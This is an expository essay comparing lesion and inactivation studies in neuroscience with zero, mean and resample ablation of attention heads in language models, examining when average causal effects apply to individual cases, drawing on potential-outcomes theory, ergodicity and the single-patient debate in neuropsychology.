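# Replacing Activity with a Group Average as a Causal Test in Brains and Neural Networks

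## Three kinds of average and two assumptions

Neuroscientists often damage, silence or stimulate a part of the brain to learn how it affects behaviour. Researchers who study artificial neural networks similarly overwrite the numbers that one part of a network produces and measure how the output changes. Both fields often use an average in place of an individual case. The average may be the value that experimenters write into the network, a group result taken to represent each patient, or a single figure that summarises the test's results over a whole dataset. How much the test shows about an individual case depends on how alike the cases are.

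One study of language models illustrates most of the ideas in this section. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, such as several countries each followed by its capital, the model can often complete a new one. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for the parts of the network this ability depends on. They examined attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier words and add a list of numbers to the model's running computation. The 12 models they studied had between 48 and 1,200 heads each.

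Earlier work had identified two kinds of attention head that might explain how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Induction heads look for a previous occurrence of the current word and attend to whatever followed it. Function-vector heads encode in their output the task that the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads by each of these behaviours, took the top 1 to 20 per cent, and replaced each head's output with its average across their task dataset. They then tested the altered model on 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, with ten examples and one question in each prompt, and counted the correct answers.

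Accuracy fell most when the function-vector heads were set to their average. Averaging the induction heads also reduced accuracy at first, but the two kinds of head behave somewhat alike, so the researchers repeated the test while leaving the top 2 per cent of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, averaging the induction heads then did about as little harm as averaging randomly chosen heads. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. Their reasoning is that if accuracy falls when a part is set to its average, the part matters for the task.

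### Activations, features, circuits and interventions

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of a neural network produces on a given input, and it varies from input to input. A unit is one member of the population under study, such as a neuron, an attention head, a patient or an input. In the experiment above, Yin and Steinhardt altered heads and counted successes over prompts, so both heads and prompts were units.

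A feature is a direction or learned component in a network's activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A direction here is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. Researchers use mixtures because one neuron often helps to represent several concepts, in brains as well as in artificial networks (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*).

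A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out a given task. Calling parts a circuit is a stronger claim than calling them important. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for the ones behind its arithmetic. Switching off the top five cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by about one point. But when they kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model did badly. The five heads are therefore necessary for much of the model's arithmetic, but they are not a circuit for it.

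An intervention sets something from outside instead of letting its usual causes set it. In the formal version that Geiger and colleagues use, the experimenter sets a variable to a constant, overriding the rule that normally computes it, and leaves every other rule alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) ties this to a view of causation from the philosophy of science: one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Observation alone cannot establish this, because an attention head might be active whenever the model does sums, and the sums might still come out right without it.

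Researchers call an intervention that disables a part an ablation, and the three common versions differ in what they write in its place.

- **Zero ablation** sets the part's activation to zero. Everything the part contributes disappears, including any constant amount that it adds whatever the text.
- **Mean ablation** sets the activation to its average over a chosen set of inputs, the reference distribution. The constant amount stays, and only the variation from input to input goes.
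- **Resample ablation** sets the activation to the value it took on another, randomly chosen input. The network receives a value that really occurred, but on the wrong occasion.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activation on input *x* into two terms, *a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*), where *μ* is the average over the reference distribution and *δ*(*x*) is the deviation from it on this input. Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation removes only *δ*(*x*). If a part produced the values 2, 4 and 9 on three texts, zero ablation would replace each value with 0, mean ablation would replace each with 5, and resample ablation might replace the 2 with 9. None of the three texts produced a 5, yet the usual argument for the mean is that it disturbs the network less. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives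 the reason as a lower risk of activations that never occur in normal operation. Yin and Steinhardt chose the mean on similar grounds and report that their findings held under other kinds of ablation.

### Lesions, inactivation and stimulation

Brain researchers have less precise tools. A lesion is tissue damage caused by a stroke, an injury or an experimenter. Inactivation silences tissue temporarily. *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* reserves "termination" for techniques that kill neurons, removing them from the circuit, and "manipulation" for temporary techniques. Cooling and drugs can inactivate a region, and in people a magnetic pulse through the skull can briefly disrupt one. According to *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, lesions, drugs and cooling act on regions of more than a cubic millimetre, a volume that holds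 many thousands of neurons.

Optogenetics is more selective. Genetic engineering makes chosen neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, and light then excites or suppresses those neurons. In *Dissecting the Prefrontal Network With Pathway-Selective Manipulation in the Macaque Brain*, Inoue and colleagues made neurons in a monkey's frontal eye field sensitive to light, then stimulated their endings with light in the superior colliculus, a structure that helps direct gaze. The monkey's eyes moved towards the place that matched the stimulated site.

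None of these procedures sets neurons to their mean. A lesion removes tissue, inactivation reduces firing towards zero, and ordinary stimulation imposes a common drive on the neurons within reach, regardless of their prior activity. Some devices can hold neurons at a set rate, but they are not typical. The closest network method to a lesion is zero ablation, but it is only a loose match because the tissue around a lesion reacts. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one small group of neurons with light produced mixed responses in the surrounding network.

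Brain experiments and mean ablation are alike in the inference they use. In a typical inactivation study, researchers silence a population of neurons, find that behaviour suffers, and conclude that the population has a causal part in that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt reason the same way in their experiment, but they set an attention head to its mean instead of silencing neurons.

### How lesion logic reached neural networks

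Researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after damage to it. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* traces this method to the nineteenth-century work of Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, openly adopted the same logic. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who propose common levels of analysis for brains and networks, treat lesions, temporary inactivation and network ablations as tests of whether a given function needs a component. The replacement values they list for networks include zero, the mean over a large distribution, added noise, and the activation from a different sample.

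He and colleagues also borrow neurology's rules for interpreting the results. In a single dissociation, damage to region A impairs one function and spares another. This can mislead, for instance when both functions depend on the same process but one is easier to disrupt. A double dissociation adds a region B whose damage does the reverse, which makes two separate mechanisms much more plausible. The arithmetic heads of Bair and colleagues show a single dissociation, with a 40-point loss in one function and a one-point loss in the other. A double dissociation would also require other heads whose removal hurts a second task but leaves arithmetic intact.

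Geiger and colleagues introduce ablation through lesion studies, then formalize the parallel with a causal model of only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the part is intact. The model is the same whether the experimenter replaces the part's activity with zero or with the mean, since either one flips the switch. Because the switch doesn't represent what the part was encoding, an ablation, like a lesion, can show whether a network uses a concept but not how.

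The logic of lesion studies may not transfer well to neural networks. Millière and Buckner agree that targeted ablation mirrors lesion research, but note that both brains and networks spread information over many neurons, each of which serves several purposes, so disabling a few neurons disturbs more than the function under test. When early experimenters disabled network nodes at random, performance declined gradually, as it does in brains, which is hard to explain if each neuron has a single job. Some neuroscientists have since used artificial networks to examine the lesion method itself. Lesion studies mostly perturb one element at a time, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* examines the causal inferences drawn from such perturbations, as a step towards measuring causal contributions in the brain.

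### Where the average enters

The word "average" covers different things in these experiments, and a study can involve one without the others.

**The mean as a value written into the system.** In mean ablation, the experimenter averages activations over many inputs and runs the network with that average in place of the original activation. The information the average keeps depends on which inputs went into it. To score their function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took a head's average activation over prompts for a single task and wrote it into a run whose examples had shuffled answers. A head scored well if this raised the probability of the correct answer, so its average must have kept some information about the task. In their ablations, they used an average across the task dataset to remove such information. A steering vector is similar to these written-in averages. It is a fixed direction,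 usually the difference between two group averages, that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour.

A group average can stand in for an individual. A neurologist may compare patients who have damage in some region with patients who do not, and take the typical deficit to show what the region does in anyone. This comparison doesn't replace activity in anyone's brain with a mean. Researchers also use an average this way when they substitute a normative connectome, a table of connection strengths between brain regions averaged over many healthy people, for a particular patient's own wiring.

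**The effect averaged over cases.** The average effect is the mean change an intervention causes in the outcome across all the units tested. Bair and colleagues used zero ablation rather than writing a mean into the model, but their 40.6-point loss is still an average over problems. Because each answer is either right or wrong, a loss of that size means that at least 40 in every 100 answers turned from right to wrong. We can't tell from the average which answers these were, or whether a few others turned from wrong to right. For their main result, Yin and Steinhardt wrote a mean into every ablated head and averaged the effect over 19 tasks, though they also report accuracy for each task.

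*Population-mean replacement* is a convenient umbrella term for using a group average in place of individual activity, wiring or response in a causal test. It is not the established name of any brain method.

### Homogeneity and context-independence

Two assumptions let us apply a conclusion about the average to an individual case. The first is homogeneity, meaning that the intervention has the same effect on every unit, up to noise. This assumption fails if, for example, a hundred people eat peanuts and one of them is allergic. The average effect on their health will be close to zero, but the effect on the allergic person can be severe.

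Context-independence is the assumption that a part's effect does not depend on the input, the task or the state of the rest of the system. For example, a car without windscreen wipers drives normally on a dry day, so an experimenter who tested it only in dry weather would wrongly conclude that wipers contribute nothing to driving.

Lesion researchers have run into both problems. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses Grobstein's argument that lesions can never prove a circuit necessary for a behaviour, because damage in one place alters how distant places work. The paper accepts this argument where the link between lesion and symptom depends on context, changes with time, or allows several routes to the same function. But it holds that researchers can sometimes infer necessity, for example when the link neither varies across individuals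 nor depends on time. These two conditions correspond to homogeneity and part of context-independence. The paper also asks whether a damaged region was ever necessary if the symptom lasts only until the surviving circuitry adapts. Temporary methods are also affected. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation can put the brain into a different state, for instance one with a different threshold for attention. A behaviour may then vanish because of the new state and not because the silenced circuit produced it.

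In networks the assumption is sometimes explicit. To avoid testing 1,024 heads one by one, Bair and colleagues switched off many at a time in varying combinations, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a regression in which each head has a fixed effect and the effects add up. The regression treats anything that depends on which other heads are off as noise. The shortcut worked fairly well in one comparison, where it took 100 evaluations to find five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 48.4 points, about the same as the 47.9-point drop from testing every head singly. But a slower search, which chose each head after removing those already chosen, reached a drop of 55.4 points. This suggests that a head's effect depends somewhat on which others are missing, although the comparison has no error bars.

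Which heads matter most for in-context learning also depends on how it is measured. Besides accuracy on worked examples, Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word-piece of a text than the 50th, a measure of in-context learning that earlier researchers had also used. In their models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this second measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew.

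The two assumptions can fail separately. Patients may differ from one another while each responds the same way every day, and a single patient may respond differently from one day to the next. When the units are inputs, however, the distinction mostly disappears. If ablating a head ruins the answer to one prompt but not to another, that same difference means both that the effect varies across units and that it depends on context.

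## What an average effect shows about single cases

Statisticians have a notation for what an intervention does to a single case, and it makes clear what must hold before anyone can apply an average to that case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets it out in a form he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit *u*, such as a patient or a prompt, and two conditions, a treatment t and a control c. *Y*(*u*, t) is the outcome the unit would have under the treatment, and *Y*(*u*, c) is the outcome it would have under the control. These are the unit's potential outcomes. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

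*Y*(*u*, t) − *Y*(*u*, c)

Suppose the unit is a prompt, the treatment sets one attention head to its mean, and the control is the normal run. *Y* might be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Mean ablation and zero ablation of the same head are therefore different treatments and may have different effects on the same prompt.

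### The outcome nobody observes

In people and animals, one of the two outcomes is always missing. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the standard one. A neurologist who examines a patient after a stroke cannot see how the patient would have done on the same day without it. We can treat flicking a light switch as showing both outcomes only if we assume that the bulb wasn't already flickering for some other reason.

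If a neural network is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, a researcher can measure the effect on a single case. They can run the network on a prompt, then run it again on the same prompt with one head overwritten, and the first run has no influence on the second. Subtracting one result from the other gives the exact effect on that prompt. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can compare the probabilities before the pick. Geiger and colleagues similarly contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, because researchers can measure and set every low-level variable of a network with perfect precision. In a brain experiment, researchers can often estimate only the average effect, but in a network they can also report the effect on each prompt.

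The average effect, written *T*, equals the difference between two means:

*T* = E[*Y*(*u*, t) − *Y*(*u*, c)] = E[*Y*(*u*, t)] − E[*Y*(*u*, c)]

Here E is the average over all units. We can measure *T* using the right-hand side because we can estimate the first mean from some units and the second from others. If treatment is assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Strokes don't occur at random, so simply comparing patients who have a lesion with people who don't gives *T* plus whatever difference the groups would have shown without the lesions.

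### Same units or same effects

Holland describes two assumptions that would let a researcher move from other units to a particular one. Unit homogeneity is the stricter. It holds for two units if both would have the same outcome under treatment and both would have the same outcome under control:

*Y*(*u*₁, t) = *Y*(*u*₂, t) and *Y*(*u*₁, c) = *Y*(*u*₂, c)

The units are then interchangeable for the purposes of the experiment. Laboratory scientists try to approximate this by preparing samples that look identical, which makes the assumption plausible but can't prove it.

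The constant-effect assumption allows units to differ at the start and requires only that the treatment shift all of them by the same amount:

*Y*(*u*, t) − *Y*(*u*, c) = *T*, for every *u*

If stimulation adds 4 points to every patient's memory test score, the effect is constant, even if one patient would otherwise score 50 and another 80. Lesion and ablation studies need this weaker form of homogeneity. The philosopher David Hume held that a cause is always followed by its effect, and Holland points out that, measurement error aside, this requires constant effects.

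Some arithmetic shows how much can go wrong without it. Suppose that silencing a brain region raises a test score by 3 points in 60 per cent of people and lowers it by 2 points in the other 40 per cent. The average effect is

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = +1

but nobody's score changes by 1. The standard deviation of the individual effects is √(0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 3²) = √6, or about 2.4, more than twice the average itself. For two people in five, the average has the wrong sign. Testing 10,000 people instead of 100 would pin down the +1 more precisely and leave those two in five exactly where they were.

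A randomised experiment may not even reveal that the effects vary. Suppose that 50 per cent of untreated patients pass a test and 70 per cent of treated patients pass it. Perhaps the treatment turned 20 per cent of patients from failing to passing and harmed nobody. But the same figures would result if it helped 50 per cent and made another 30 per cent fail. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because no patient is in both groups. With a network, a researcher can run the same 100 prompts with and without an ablation and count the answers that changed in each direction.

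### The outcome at the mean and the mean outcome

So far, the average has been a summary of effects. Mean ablation also uses an average as a replacement activation, which raises a separate difficulty. Let *a* be a part's activation, *μ* its mean over the reference distribution, and *f* the function that maps the activation to an outcome, with everything else held fixed. Running the network with the activation set to its mean gives *f*(*μ*), which usually differs from the network's normal average outcome, E[*f*(*a*)].

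To see by how much, approximate *f* near the mean by a straight line plus a curve:

*f*(*a*) ≈ *f*(*μ*) + *f*′(*μ*)(*a* − *μ*) + ½*f*″(*μ*)(*a* − *μ*)²

Now average both sides over the inputs. The middle term vanishes because the deviations above and below the mean cancel out, and the average of the squared deviations is the variance, which leaves

E[*f*(*a*)] ≈ *f*(*μ*) + ½*f*″(*μ*)Var(*a*)

The gap depends on how sharply *f* curves, given by its second derivative *f*″, and on how much the activation varies. If *f* is a straight line, there is no gap. Suppose *f* squares its input and the activation is 2, 4 and 9 on three texts. The mean activation is 5 and *f*(5) is 25, but the three squares average about 33.7. The difference, about 8.7, equals the variance of the activation.

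This approximation works for gentle curves and a modest spread, but many parts of a neural network behave more like switches. Suppose a downstream neuron fires whenever the activation feeding it exceeds 1, and this activation is 3 on 40 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. The neuron normally fires on 40 per cent of inputs. The mean activation is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is above the threshold, so under mean ablation the neuron fires on every input. The formula wrongly predicts no gap between the two firing rates, because a step has no curvature at 1.2.

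In this example, zero ablation would disturb the neuron less than mean ablation. It would stop the neuron from firing on the 40 per cent of inputs where it normally fires, while the mean makes it fire on the 60 per cent where it normally doesn't. If the threshold were 2, the mean would silence the neuron just as zero does. Which replacement is less disruptive depends on how the next part of the network uses the value.

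A gap can also appear without a curve or threshold if the next step multiplies the activation by another that varies with it. Suppose two activations are both 2 on half the inputs and both 0 on the other half. Their product is 4 half the time and averages 2. If the experimenter fixes the first at its mean of 1, the product equals the second activation, which averages 1. The average product falls because the activations no longer vary together, even though each keeps the same mean.

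### Averaging across parts instead of inputs

An experimenter can also average across several parts on one input. For example, if two neurons have activations *a*₁ = 4 and *a*₂ = 0, and the next stage of the network computes *a*₁ − *a*₂, the result is 4. If the experimenter replaces both activations with their mean, 2, the group's average activity stays the same, but the result becomes 2 − 2 = 0 and the signal is lost.

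The loss depends on how the next stage uses the neurons. If it added their activities, the result would be 4 both before and after the replacement. Averaging doesn't change a weighted sum when all the weights are equal, but always makes it zero when the weights add up to zero, as they do in a subtraction. A researcher who records only the group's average activity can't tell these cases apart.

The two neurons can also have an average activity of 2 in many ways. The pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all average 2, but the subtraction turns them into 4, 0 and −4. What happens when the group's average activity is 2 therefore depends on which pair produces it.

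Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this problem with a hypothetical medical example. Researchers find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, and that one (LDL) causes heart disease while the other (HDL) prevents it. Spirtes and Scheines assign these invented risks:

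| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium may bring the risk to 10 per cent or to 80 per cent, depending on how the treatment changes HDL and LDL. With the proportions of high HDL and high LDL that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the risk in the whole population is about 48 per cent, so the same instruction could protect the patient or do serious harm. They call such a manipulation ambiguous because it specifies the aggregate but not the components that affect the risk.

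A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the drug tested happened to raise HDL and lower LDL, the trial would show a benefit, but it would not show that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider a single figure of this kind misleading. They would rather give the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent, assign probabilities to the possible components, or answer "can't tell".

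An aggregate can have an unambiguous effect. In a second version of the example, both routes to medium cholesterol give a 30 per cent risk of heart disease, so the effect on heart disease is the same by either route. The effect on another disease that depends only on HDL still varies with the route. Whether an aggregate is a sound variable for prediction can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted.

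Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, turn this into a rule for building aggregates. They put two detailed states in the same class only if producing one gives each outcome the same probability as producing the other, so it doesn't matter which the experimenter picks. By this standard, the average firing rate of a group of neurons is a proper causal variable only when every firing pattern with that average has the same effects. Of the two cases above, only the addition meets this standard.

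Chalupka and colleagues tried their method on 100 simulated neurons. Half responded to bars in an image, with a pulse for a horizontal bar and a 30-hertz rhythm for a vertical one, each 80 per cent of the time. The other half ignored the image and fell into a rhythm of their own about half the time. The method sorted the recordings by how likely each image was to cause them, and it recovered the correct classes. Sorting the recordings by similarity would have split each true class according to the irrelevant rhythm. The test was easy, because the researchers used 10,000 images and designed them knowing which features mattered.

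### From groups to individuals over time

Psychologists have argued about the step from groups to individuals under the name of ergodicity, a term from physics. A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same statistical picture as measuring one person many times. Peter Molenaar brought the idea into psychology in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). ("Idiographic" research studies individuals in their own right.)

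Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates the two conditions for normally distributed processes. The process must be stationary, meaning that its average level stays constant, it has no cycles, and the correlation between its values at two moments depends only on the time between them. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that every person follows exactly the same model of change. Molenaar argues that learning, development and adaptation nearly always break the first condition because they involve growth or decline. The same reasoning would apply to a brain recovering from an injury.

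An association found across people can reverse within one person. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, yet when any one person tries to go faster, they make more mistakes. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* and report a similar difference in brain scans. They used data from more than 4,000 young people who pressed a button when an arrow appeared and had to hold back when a stop signal followed. The researchers compared average brain response with average reaction time across people, and also tracked how the two varied from trial to trial within each person. The two analyses disagreed in many brain networks, and in some the association changed sign.

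The group analysis used the difference in brain activity between successful stopping and ordinary responding, whereas the individual analysis used the signal itself, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different measures. Both analyses are also observational, so although they show that a correlation across people is a poor guide to what happens within one person, they don't show whether the effect of an intervention would vary as much.

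In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) compared group and individual results in six samples of 87 to 94 people, with each person assessed as many times as there were people in the sample. The means agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than across the group. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes another result from this work: people who felt more fear also avoided more, but in some individuals fear and avoidance were unrelated over time, and in a few, more fear went with less avoidance.

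Fisher and colleagues concluded that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) think this is too strict, as they explain in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. If people differ in ways that a researcher can measure, the inference can hold once the researcher adjusts for those differences. Randomisation also deals with unmeasured differences, and they think it lets a researcher read a treatment effect as applying within the average person, provided things are stable over time.

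*Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) supports them with a hypothetical case. A researcher finds that every person he follows becomes less anxious by the same amount after a drink. When he surveys a large group on one evening, the people who have drunk more are more anxious, because people who usually drink more are also usually more anxious. The process is not ergodic, since the averages differ from person to person. But if the drink causes the drop in anxiety, its effect is constant, and a randomised trial would find the right figure for everyone. The result of an intervention therefore applies to each individual if the effect is constant. Randomisation alone does not guarantee this, because the "average person" in the earlier example gains 1 point and no real person does.

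### Adding inputs that show no effect

When the units are inputs, the average effect depends on which inputs the researcher includes. Daniel Tan's informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* (2024) shows how this can mislead researchers testing neural networks. If an intervention raises some measure of a model's behaviour on one dataset and does nothing on another, the average effect across the pooled data is still positive. A researcher who checks only that average will conclude that the intervention works as predicted, although it does so on only one of the datasets.

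Suppose the effect is +2 on each of 50 prompts and 0 on each of 150 others. The average over all 200 is +0.5, and a reader who sees only that average can't distinguish a large effect on a quarter of the prompts from a small effect on all of them. A significance test wouldn't reveal the problem, since the average is about eight standard errors above zero. Tan reports running into this problem twice, once with a learned feature and once with steering vectors.

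### What an average can answer

For some questions, the average is the right quantity. Holland's example is a state education director who must choose one reading programme for all first-year pupils and wants the highest average score. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) describes a farmer who cares about the yield of a whole field, not any particular lettuce. A company deciding whether to remove a component from a model for all its users faces a similar choice, if the test prompts resemble what those users type and gains on some prompts can make up for losses on others.

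Even here, a planner can use the average only to choose between treating everyone and treating no one. In the example with effects of +3 and −2, treating everyone would gain an average of 1 point per person. Treating only the 60 per cent who benefit would gain 1.8 points per person, averaged over the whole population, but the planner would need to know who they are.

### Designs that show variation

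The most direct way to learn about a single case is to test it repeatedly. Zuidersma and colleagues recommend the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatment and placebo in random order. Such a trial assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on when the test takes place, which Holland calls temporal stability, and that an earlier exposure leaves no lasting change, which he calls causal transience. Brief inactivation of a brain region may come close to meeting both assumptions, but a permanent lesion can't, because it can't be undone. Repeated testing also yields an average, taken over one patient's occasions, so it can still miss an effect that depends on the patient's state.

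Researchers can also divide the population into strata, such as age groups or types of prompt, and estimate the average effect in each. If these averages differ by more than chance would explain, the effect is not constant. If they agree, Holland says only that a constant effect may be plausible. The effect could still vary within each stratum. For example, if 60 per cent of every stratum gained 3 points and 40 per cent lost 2, the average in each would be +1.

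Researchers should choose the strata before they see the results. In the discussion below his note, Tan suggests measuring how much of the variation a suspected factor explains. But he warns that trying one factor after another until something fits amounts to p-hacking, or searching data for a publishable result. He has the same worry about dropping inputs until the remaining ones agree.

In a network, researchers can go further and report the effect on every input they tested, including how many effects went in each direction. Tan recommends reporting at least the variance with the mean, though a large variance doesn't show what caused it. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, Speelman and McGann (2020) similarly argue that psychologists should report how many individuals show an effect as well as its average. According to McManus,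 Young and Sweetman (2023), psychologists often report only the group result even when their design would let them examine individuals.

If each person or animal experiences only one condition, researchers can still compare the distributions of outcomes in the two groups. A constant effect would shift the distribution by *T* without changing its shape, so a clear difference in spread counts against it. Matching spreads are weak evidence that the effect is constant. For example, if half the subjects would score 0 without treatment and half would score 1, a treatment that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 leaves both the average and the spread unchanged.

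## Single patients and patient groups in brain-damage research

Cognitive neuropsychologists study people with brain damage to learn how normal cognition works. If an injury takes away one ability and spares another, the two probably depend on at least partly different processes. One patient studied by Alfonso Caramazza had great difficulty naming fruits and vegetables but none naming tools or furniture. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) cites this case as support for the idea that we store words by category. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* (Hart, Berndt and Caramazza) points out that this reasoning assumes damage impairs cognition in ways that reflect its normal organisation. If an injured brain built new processes instead, a patient's mistakes would reveal little about other people's cognition.

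Here, a double dissociation means a pair of patients with opposite deficits. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, in which the impaired task may just be harder. Damasceno takes this warning from Tim Shallice's book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Researchers can establish either kind of dissociation from test scores alone, without knowing where the damage is.

Even a double dissociation may not show that two tasks depend on largely separate mechanisms. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Suppose two tasks share nine steps and each has one step of its own. If one patient loses the first task's extra step and another loses the second's, the two patients show a perfect double dissociation, even though the tasks share nine of their ten steps.

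### The argument against averaging patients

Caramazza (1986) argued in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* that researchers should base such inferences on single patients. Caramazza and McCloskey (1988) defended this position in *The case for single-patient studies*.

The argument against averaging brain-damaged patients' test scores is that the average may describe a cognitive system that none of them has. Apart from noise, a patient's score depends on the system the patient had before the injury and on what the injury did to it. When researchers average healthy people's scores, they can assume that everyone's cognitive system is much the same. They can't assume that injuries are the same, because strokes and other diseases never damage two brains in exactly the same way. The patients in a group may therefore now have quite different cognitive systems.

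To average only patients with the same damage, researchers would have to match them by functional damage, meaning which process has failed and how badly. A brain scan doesn't show this, and a diagnosis such as Broca's aphasia, a disorder of effortful and halting speech, can cover patients with different functional impairments. Researchers would therefore have to test each patient in detail. By the time they had shown that the patients were alike in every relevant way, they would have a complete set of single-patient studies, and the average would add nothing. Caramazza made the strongest form of this claim in *Theoretical and Methodological Considerations in Aphasia Research and Practice* (1986), a conference paper whose subtitle limits valid inferences about normal language to single-patient studies.

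Two invented patients show what can go wrong. Irregular words such as "yacht" are hard to read aloud unless the reader already knows them, while made-up words such as "blick" have to be sounded out. Suppose that the two patients read the following percentages correctly:

| | Irregular words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| Typical healthy reader | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 55 | 95 |
| Patient B | 95 | 55 |
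| Average of A and B | 75 | 75 |

Averaging removes the double dissociation, which is the most informative part of the data. The average shows a mild problem that affects both kinds of word equally, though neither patient's problem is mild or equal across the two. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would probably look for one damaged process shared by both kinds of reading.

The average also depends on which patients are in the group. With eight patients like A and two like B, the averages would be 63 per cent for irregular words and 87 per cent for made-up words. A hospital with two patients like A and eight like B would report the opposite result. *Heterogeneity of deficits in developmental dyslexia and implications for methodology* raises the same objection to studies that compare dyslexic people as a group with other readers. It argues that averaging people who have different functional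 deficits has no theoretical justification.

### Universality and sameness of damage

Caramazza accepts universality, the assumption that healthy people share one basic cognitive design, but rejects homogeneity of damage, the assumption that the patients in a group have lost the same part of that design. In Holland's terms, the patients may have been interchangeable units before they fell ill, but the damage each then suffered was a different treatment.

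Single-patient studies depend on universality as much as group studies do, because researchers use one person's deficits to infer how everybody reads or names objects. The inference fails if the patient read in an unusual way before the injury, and researchers rarely have test results from before a stroke to check this.

Universality requires people to use the same processes, for example to read, but those processes could be in slightly different places in different people's brains. Damasceno observes that brains differ enough for lesions of the same size and type in the same place to produce different symptoms. This variation makes a single patient a poor guide to what a brain region does, especially as one lesion usually affects several areas of cortex and the fibres beneath them.

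### In defence of groups

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, rejected the claim that only single patients can reveal how normal cognition works. They thought the dispute over groups and single cases was unproductive, and that researchers should ask how best to form abstractions that matter to cognitive theory. Their objection is reasonable because single-patient studies also use averages. Patient A's 55 per cent is an average over many words, and perhaps over several days. The patient might read short words perfectly and fail on every long one. If researchers may average over words that are alike in the relevant way, it isn't obvious why they may never average over patients. Caramazza would answer that researchers must first show that the patients are alike in the relevant way.

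Robertson (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, went further and argued that group designs are the best way to study whether cognition consists of separate modules. Single-case studies have their own weaknesses. A patient may succeed at a task by using an unusual strategy, or fail because of a bad day. Many also compare the patient with only a few healthy people, which makes it easier to mistake ordinary variation for a deficit.

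One patient can't show how performance changes with the severity of damage either, because that takes more than one data point. Halai, Woollams and Lambon Ralph (2017) add that a field that studied only single cases could end up with as many theories as patients. Clinicians would then have no basis for applying findings from one patient to another.

Shallice has defended averaging on practical grounds. Cipolotti, Healy and colleagues (2015), including Shallice, concede that any averaging of patients risks creating artefacts, but argue that a researcher who insisted on removing every possible artefact would never obtain useful results. The risk therefore has to be weighed against the benefit of a larger sample. This argument makes part of the dispute empirical, because data can show how much distortion a particular kind of averaging causes. It doesn't refute Caramazza, who was asking when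 an inference is valid.

### Case series and exceptions

In a case series, researchers give the same tests to many patients but analyse each patient's results separately. Myrna Schwartz and Gary Dell argued for this design in 2010. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) explain in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* that a group study treats differences between patients as noise around the mean, whereas Schwartz and Dell treat them as data that a theory should explain.

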